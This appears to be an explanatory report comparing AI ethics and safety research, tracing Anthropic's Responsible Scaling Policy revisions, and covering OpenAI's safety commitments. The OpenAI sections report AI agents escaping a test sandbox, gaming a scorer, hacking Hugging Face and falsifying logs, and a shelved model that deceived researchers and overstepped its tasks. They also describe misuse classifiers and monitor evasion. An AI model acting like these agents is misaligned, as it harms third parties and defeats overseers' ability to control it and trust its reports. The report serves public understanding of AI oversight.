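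| Shared problem | Emphasis in ethics research | Emphasis in safety research |
|---|---|---|
| Poor tests and benchmarks | Whether results are fair | Whether the system is robust, misusable or uncontrollable |
| Weak governance | Who is liable and accountable | Whether the system is reliable throughout its life |
| Undisclosed training data | Copyright, illegal content, accountability | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
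| Conditions that change after training | Whether fairness breaks down | Whether performance breaks down |
| Opaque decisions | Explanations that people can use | The mechanisms inside the model |

The two fields engage each other most directly over values. About three in ten bridging papers deal with moral reasoning and a quarter with teaching a model what people want, and the shares are similar for confronting papers. Among disengaged papers, the share is one in ten for each topic. Bridging papers might use a safety technique to give a system a set of values, while confronting papers examine whether the values of people who disagree can be combined into a single target. None of the 91 bridging and confronting papers deals with resistance to adversarial attacks, a topic in a fifth of disengaged papers.

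### A refused applicant and two kinds of transparency

Ethics research and safety research can each help with opaque decisions. Suppose the bank has a language model write to refused applicants, and one of them learns that her credit history is too short. An ethics researcher would ask whether she can understand the explanation, act on it and appeal. She could act on "You have two years of credit history and need three", but not on "Your profile scored poorly".

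But a clear explanation can be false. Safety researchers who study misleading accounts of a model's reasoning would ask whether the length of her credit history actually caused the refusal. A tester could resubmit her application with a five-year history and see the estimated risk of default fall from 31% to 30%. If changing only her postcode lowered it to 18%, the letter was wrong, and she might wait another year for nothing. (Researchers in both fields use tests of this kind.)

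Safety researchers can also look inside the model for the features that drive its estimate, although these methods produce errors too. For example, a probe designed to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only be detecting the word "not".

Once the tester has found the effect of the postcode, the bank faces an ethical question, because postcodes can indirectly reveal ethnicity. Amsterdam tried to keep them out of Smart Check for this reason. Somebody has to decide whether the bank may use them, correct the letter and reconsider the applications it has already refused. If safety and ethics staff work separately, safety staff might describe the model accurately in a technical report that no applicant reads, and ethics staff might approve a helpful letter that is untrue.

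### Should the fields join?

Ethics and safety researchers have good reasons to keep some distance from each other. Groups with different assumptions can pursue different ideas, and forcing the two approaches together might weaken both. Confrontation can also expose assumptions that a polite joint panel would leave unexamined. Gebru and colleagues made a point about power that the pause letter's signatories had largely passed over, and they might have softened it in a joint letter.

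Ethics researchers also have reason to fear a merger in which safety researchers set the terms. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI*, experts discussed meetings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which was set up to bring the fields together. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempt to bridge the fields "didn't quite work this year". The paper warns that unifying them from above could lead to academic gatekeeping.

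However, this separation causes problems. Transformer reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, reinvent existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream academic work. Roytburg and Miller see the same split in policy and argue that major reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not deal with long-term catastrophe. Bristow and colleagues worry that sorting people into two camps makes it harder to hear those who agree with parts of each.

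Safeguards can also work against each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups. A safety team that measured only toxicity would miss this bias, which an ethics team might then discover after release. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups fairly.

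Collaborating on particular problems seems more promising than merging the fields, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend only that. Researchers can test a filter for both toxicity and bias without agreeing on the probability of human extinction. But the case for collaboration still rests mainly on argument, because counting how papers discuss each other cannot show whether joint work produces better AI systems. Researchers could test this by giving the same model to a safety team, an ethics team and a mixed team, and comparing the faults each finds.

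## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its dropped pause commitment

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause, arguing that one company could not make the world safer by stopping alone. That November it decided that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, although it no longer promised to do so.

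### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic built the policy from if-then commitments. If a model reached a stated level of capability, Anthropic had to have a stated set of safeguards in place, and if they weren't ready, it had to pause development and release until they were. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic set detailed requirements for ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what safeguards models several generations away would need.

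Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped firm requirements would push its own staff to finish safeguards on time, and that competitors would adopt similar policies. It had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, it could use the evidence to persuade governments to act. The first two hopes largely came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the EU have since begun to require them.

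If-then commitments allow people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive to still agree on what to do if it does. But the company has to notice when the condition has been met. From October 2024, Anthropic had to make a positive case that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after admitting that it had finished one round three days late. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

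### The threshold for chemical and biological weapons

A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Such a model needs ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic activated for the relevant models in May 2025.

Some of these safeguards protect against misuse. Anthropic's 2024 plan had four layers:

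1. Access controls let vetted users, such as safety testers, work with looser restrictions than the public.
2. Classifiers, which are separate AI models, score each request and each reply for dangerous content. They score a reply while the main model is still writing it, so they can cut it off.
3. A slower monitoring system scans conversations with a cheap model and passes suspicious ones to a stronger model.
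4. A response team finds and patches jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the other safeguards.

Other safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who stole them could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic planned to require several people to authorise access to the weights, and to plant fake weights to catch intruders.

On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements. Until then, the only insiders it did not have to guard against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change extended that exemption to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of amateurs, who were more likely to use a jailbreak than stolen weights. The argument is sensible, but a company that writes its own standard can usually find a sensible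 reason to relax it just before it has to comply.

Deciding whether a model had crossed the threshold proved harder than Anthropic had expected. Its models eventually passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But a model that passes a written test may still be little help to a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish. When in doubt, Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking competitors and governments to do the same.

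### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that small groups will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
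| Helping expert teams to make new and far deadlier weapons | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems that a company relies on heavily | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how the company monitors them | Make a strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely |
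| Automating research, including AI research | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, test the models' alignment and publish reports with outside review | Make a strong argument that no user, insider or AI system will cause a catastrophe |

The "strong argument" resembles a safety case, except that no regulator decides whether it is strong enough. Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", though it expects to meet those in the first and third rows. It gave up promises about stronger safeguards that it would need later. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

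Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. In one, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In the other, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. A single careless competitor close behind would rule out both, so the policy is unlikely to require a delay in a tight race.

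To compensate, Anthropic added two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them. Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, describe what its models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe, which safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. They also explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks, and they cover some models that it uses only internally.

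The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each report. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the report also needs approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its public mission. Outside review is required only if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. In February, none of Anthropic's models counted as highly capable for this purpose.

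### Why Anthropic says it cannot stop alone

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to society depends on every developer, so if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development. Anthropic also argues that the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Suppose four developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The combined risk is about 3.9%. If one of them stops and the others carry on as before, the risk falls to 3.0%. If the other three respond by rushing for the customers it has left behind, and the risk from each rises to 1.5%, the combined risk goes up to 4.4%. In this example a pause backfires only if the remaining companies each become at least a third more dangerous. (The numbers are invented.)

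The argument therefore depends on how competitors would respond, and Anthropic offers little evidence on that. It concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. All four companies could use the same argument to justify carrying on. Williams and Freund add that the calculation leaves out a benefit of pausing. By giving up revenue, a company would send a credible signal that the danger was serious, which might help bring about collective action.

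Anthropic also argues that no single company can provide some safeguards alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, whose highest security level for model weights, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. RAND says SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. This is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it explains less well why Anthropic moved SL4, the level below, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's case for that change has to depend on cost and competition.

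Anthropic thought politics had made the problem worse. It had hoped that governments would act as AI became more capable, but they had come to favour competitiveness and growth, and there had been little progress on safety at the federal level in the United States. Google had also cited competition when it deleted its exclusions on weapons and surveillance, but Anthropic explained its change in much more detail.

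### Was the promise ever unconditional?

Some defenders of the change point out that the old policy always had an escape clause, though the clause was narrow at first. Williams and Freund quote the 2023 version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", so ordinary competition would not have qualified. One example was a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

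Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version of the policy, of October 2024. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, but it would then have to press the US government to regulate. From that point the promise depended on competitors' behaviour, but the condition was in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

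So the promise was nearly unconditional for its first year and much weaker for the next 16 months, though a reader of the opening page would not have noticed the difference. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document that it could revise. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. That criticism seems fair, and the uncorrected impression counts against the company more than the clause itself.

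### Trust, precedent and self-grading

Williams and Freund write that their first reaction to version 3.0 was "rather negative". They thought that without the pause commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks a clear promise to pause faces a scandal and perhaps new regulation, but the reaction will be milder if it publishes a long report that admits to high risk and explains why it is going ahead.

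They also worried that other companies could now cite Anthropic to justify weakening their own promises, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Eleven companies had adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and many had modelled theirs on it.

Their view became more positive after a closer look. They reasoned that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to understate the risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise openly, explain why and publish more. They preferred the last option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They were less troubled than other critics partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

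Their reasoning is persuasive if those were the only options, but Williams and Freund themselves suggest others. Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff or amount of money for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Either step would have placed a fairly small burden on the company and would not have depended on competitors.

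Their remaining objection is that Anthropic is "grading its own homework", since it sets the goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. The Roadmap supports this objection. By April 2026 Anthropic had met its goal of launching ambitious security projects, which required only that the projects start, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A harder and more specific goal was to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty scheme, which pays outsiders to report them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, but Anthropic itself ran the comparison and declared the result.

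### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The changes, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists, go in both directions:

- Version 3.1 (2 April) states that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it. The current wording is that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which is not a promise.
- Version 3.2 (29 April) lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and requires its approval for the choice of reviewers. This weakens the charge of self-grading, because the power no longer lies only with managers.
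- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefines the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model used to cross it by significantly helping an expert team. It now has to substitute for one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit, which seems a higher bar.
- Version 3.4 (8 July) requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions. It also reduces the number of employees who must see the full Risk Report, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. But it had earlier presented this wide readership as a check on excessive redaction.

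Anthropic has had particular difficulty applying its thresholds for automated AI research. Until February 2026, a model crossed the lower of the two thresholds if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would then have to publish a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On 10 February it said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confirming this was becoming difficult and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

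Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 without waiting for the model to reach the lower threshold. This counts against the natural suspicion that the company removed the threshold because its models were about to reach it.

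Version 3.4 gives two ways to meet the remaining threshold. The first is that AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. For example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the usual yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and a doubled pace would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year.

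Progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Suppose that progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since two years of threefold progress make ninefold (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady trend may just continue. It admits the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

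### What the Risk Reports and their reviewers found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, starting before any review was compulsory. In its first Risk Report, published in February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that automating research with Opus 4.6 or weaker models would lead to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

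METR was less critical of the separate report on sabotage. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but considered several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but a company can't have such evidence before it releases a model, and the original policy required safeguards to be ready by then.

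The second Risk Report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, partly because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

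The August report also revealed a failure in the ASL-3 safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the classifiers had not been running on exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it wrote the February report, and in August it changed that report's verdict on known types of weapon for the worse. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, which limits the danger, but for most of a year Anthropic wrongly believed that the best-developed safeguard in its policy was fully in place. The episode gives some support to Risk Reports, since Anthropic had to correct its earlier verdict in public.

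Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, approved of how Anthropic reported both the total risk from its models and the risk they add to what other companies' models already pose. But his *Anthropic Risk Report* complained that Anthropic several times conceded a version of an objection without changing its conclusion. He also found it odd that Anthropic did not include cyberattacks among the main threats. Williams and Freund noted that version 3.0 of the policy had dropped its references to cyberattacks without explanation. Anthropic may think cyberattacks are unlikely to be catastrophic enough, but readers who want to know the overall risk from its models would still want them covered.

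Outside reviewers have worked under restrictions. When METR's staff reviewed the section on misalignment in October, they saw only the internal Risk Report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review "relatively lightweight" and expected different terms in future.

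In November METR published a much deeper investigation of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that it was 1.97, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed how close the number was to 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

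METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That range is too wide to show which side of a twofold threshold Anthropic is on. Readers cannot narrow it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the information could help other developers speed up. That would be a real danger, so the facts most relevant to this threshold may also be the hardest to publish.

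### Meeting the threshold

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page at the time. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before the disclosure, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold.

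Relying on expectations is sensible because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time test scores show it. Late detection is a basic weakness in an if-then commitment, and Anthropic acknowledged in its previous filing, of 2 November, that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

Under the original design, meeting such a threshold would have required Anthropic to have strong enough safeguards ready or to pause, unless the escape clause applied. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold calls for the measures in Anthropic's own plan, such as logging all critical development work and publishing Risk Reports with outside review. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

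Anthropic then did more than the policy required. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This supports the company's claim that dropping the commitment did not mean it would never pause. It also weakens the argument that pausing alone is too damaging for a company. But pausing general release does not in itself stop a company from training new models or using them for its own research, and this threshold concerns internal research.

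### Amodei's proposals for legislation

If one company cannot contain the risk alone, the obvious remedy is a law that binds all of them. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was doing less to get such a law than its own argument implied it should. Anthropic has since done considerably more. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require every frontier developer to publish regular risk reports and use independent evaluators, which would turn parts of version 3.0 into law.

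Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, went further in November and proposed five elements for legislation:

1. risk assessment requirements
2. testing and auditing
3. evaluators who work inside the companies
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors
5. controls on the pace of the most advanced AI development

Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. But the essay says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators without waiting for a law to require it.

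These proposals fit the policy's argument. A speed limit that applied to every American developer would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down, and an outside authority could judge whether a company's "strong argument" for safety was strong enough. Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make the proposals wrong, though critics can reasonably ask why a company that helped set the pace should also help write the limit.

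American law does not bind developers in China, which is a harder problem. In an earlier essay that autumn, Amodei proposed that the United States try to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Without such coordination, American legislators could use Anthropic's own argument to reject a strict speed limit, on the grounds that a country that slows down alone lets less careful ones set the pace.

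## OpenAI's safety commitments, from a research pledge to a shelved model

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised in 2023 to spend a fifth of its computing power on controlling very capable AI, but reportedly never did. It also adopted a framework for deciding which models are safe enough to release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking ability and broke into another company's systems. Two months later, OpenAI shelved a model that had done badly in alignment tests, a kind of stop that Anthropic had declined to promise.

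### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than all of humanity combined. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a researcher, led the team. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to steer such a system or prevent it from going rogue. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

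The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it was a share of what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 and not of what it would acquire later. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power that year and doubled its capacity annually. A team with a steady 20 units would have had a fifth of the total in the first year but only a fortieth in the fourth. (The numbers are invented.)

OpenAI apparently never allocated even this promised computing power, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2024). Outsiders had no records to check their claims against. OpenAI had not published a yearly schedule or named anyone who could demand the team's share.

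Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, less than a year after the announcement. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into the company's broader research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman (2024).

The groups that took over some of this work did not last long either. John Schulman, a co-founder who had taken charge of alignment research, followed Leike to Anthropic in August 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by then. In October OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a team it had created in September 2024.

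OpenAI still does alignment research, and the closed team's work may have continued elsewhere in the company. Outsiders can ask whether a dedicated team has received its budget, but once its members have joined other teams, nobody outside the company can tell how much time and computing power they get for safety.

### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers dangerous capabilities, such as helping people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The April 2025 version sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

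The framework divides the decisions as follows:

- OpenAI's staff test the model and its safeguards.
- The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards the model needs.
- OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
- The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release.

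The advisers therefore cannot block a release. They know far more about the models than Google's short-lived external council would have known about Google's products, but they too depend on executives who are also responsible for revenue. The board committee is the stronger check if it learns of a problem in time and is willing to overrule the chief executive.

Reviewers with the power to delay a model also need test results early enough to use that power well. According to Fortune's sources, staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024.

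Part of this arrangement has legal force. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who approved OpenAI's 2025 corporate restructuring in return for a binding agreement on safety. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, explaining how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. The company kept the Preparedness Framework as the basis for its precautions beyond those laws.

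The Preparedness Framework has an escape clause similar to Anthropic's. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The test that reached Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an AI agent has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most advanced public model, and others on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

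Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from other agents and from outside systems. But agents began communicating through a shared internal service, and hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, and got into its servers.

Hugging Face had no part in the test, but it had to deal with the break-in, and its investigators reconstructed about 17,600 attack actions from the logs to work out what had happened. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it occurred. It announced the incident on 21 July. Douglas and colleagues ask who decides on a risk, who benefits and who is exposed. In this case, OpenAI chose to run the test and stood to learn from it, while Hugging Face bore a risk it had never accepted.

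The test OpenAI was using to measure a danger was itself dangerous, and more so the better its models were at hacking. Running many agents added to the risk. To use invented numbers again, if each of 20,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of the sandbox, the chance that at least one would succeed was 86%. Because the agents could communicate, one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others. A large run may therefore need a more secure sandbox than a single trial does.

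The Preparedness Framework was poorly suited to this risk. It focused on the safeguards a model needed before release, and required them during development only for models at the Critical level. An internal test of a less capable model could still harm people outside the company. A risk manager who began by asking what could go wrong while thousands of agents practised hacking would have had reason to demand stronger barriers and an alarm that worked within hours.

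### What METR found, and on what terms

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many joined although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

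The trouble started because some of the benchmark's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given those tasks usually began looking for ways to cheat. They collaborated on a general method of fooling the automated scorer. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack on Hugging Face was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The attack was also unnecessary. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they acted as if the scorer would also check how they got each answer. METR understood that OpenAI had never added that check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

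Checking beforehand that every task had a solution would have removed the usual trigger for cheating, but the models would still have been prone to cheat when stuck, or to pursue a test score even when this harmed a third party. This is reward hacking on a much larger scale than when safety researchers described it in 2016 as one of the field's problems.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful falsifications, all minor. This is still serious for risk management, because a company that relies on such records to supervise its agents needs to know that the agents can't alter them.

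METR's account of what the agents did is detailed, but its agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, OpenAI's internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its experiments. It admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls in drafting, but it stood by its conclusions.

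That admission points to a problem with any investigation that depends on an invitation: investigators may consider whether they will be invited back, which air accident investigators do not have to do. METR has since called for independent investigations that would trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and assess whether a developer's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones to establish the basic facts sooner.

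### What OpenAI changed

The incident led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks, Seetharaman reported. During the pause it increased its monitoring of agents and isolated its test environments more thoroughly.

OpenAI imposed more restrictions in August, while it was testing its next model, Astra. It said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced tighter controls on network access and permissions across its research systems. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and began preparing a new version of its safety framework (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls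 as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026)).

OpenAI took these costly steps while Anthropic was insisting that its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to release new models but also to avoid another scandal.

GPT-6 Astra came out in September, several weeks late. OpenAI's safety overview for the model describes universal monitoring of agents' activity, including their written reasoning. It also describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so a model that fails should not reach even the company's own staff. In October, METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that agents could avoid the monitoring in use on 21 July in several ways.

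### The model that missed the bar

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026). Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests.

GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in testing, it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal). These faults are especially dangerous in a model meant to work alone, because there may be no one watching when it exceeds its instructions.

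Stopping this model was easier than keeping the Superalignment pledge, partly because OpenAI had tests that the model could clearly fail before a launch date. The pledge had no comparable point at which it would have become clear that the research team was short of computing power. By September, OpenAI also had a procedure for blocking a model because of a bad alignment result. The Preparedness Framework's thresholds might not have stopped a model whose main fault was dishonesty, because they concern what a model is able to do.

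The hack had also made it riskier for OpenAI to go ahead. It had shown the company what a model that ignored its limits might do. By early September Bonta had opened an investigation, and a second runaway agent would have been far harder to excuse than the first.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by stopping. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, so its customers already had a strong product. They would also have had little use for an assistant that lied to them and opened applications without permission, which gave OpenAI a commercial as well as a safety reason to withhold the model. A profitable model that pleased its users but endangered other people would be a harder test of OpenAI's commitments.

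OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention problems that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in its coding tool substantially reduce these omissions.

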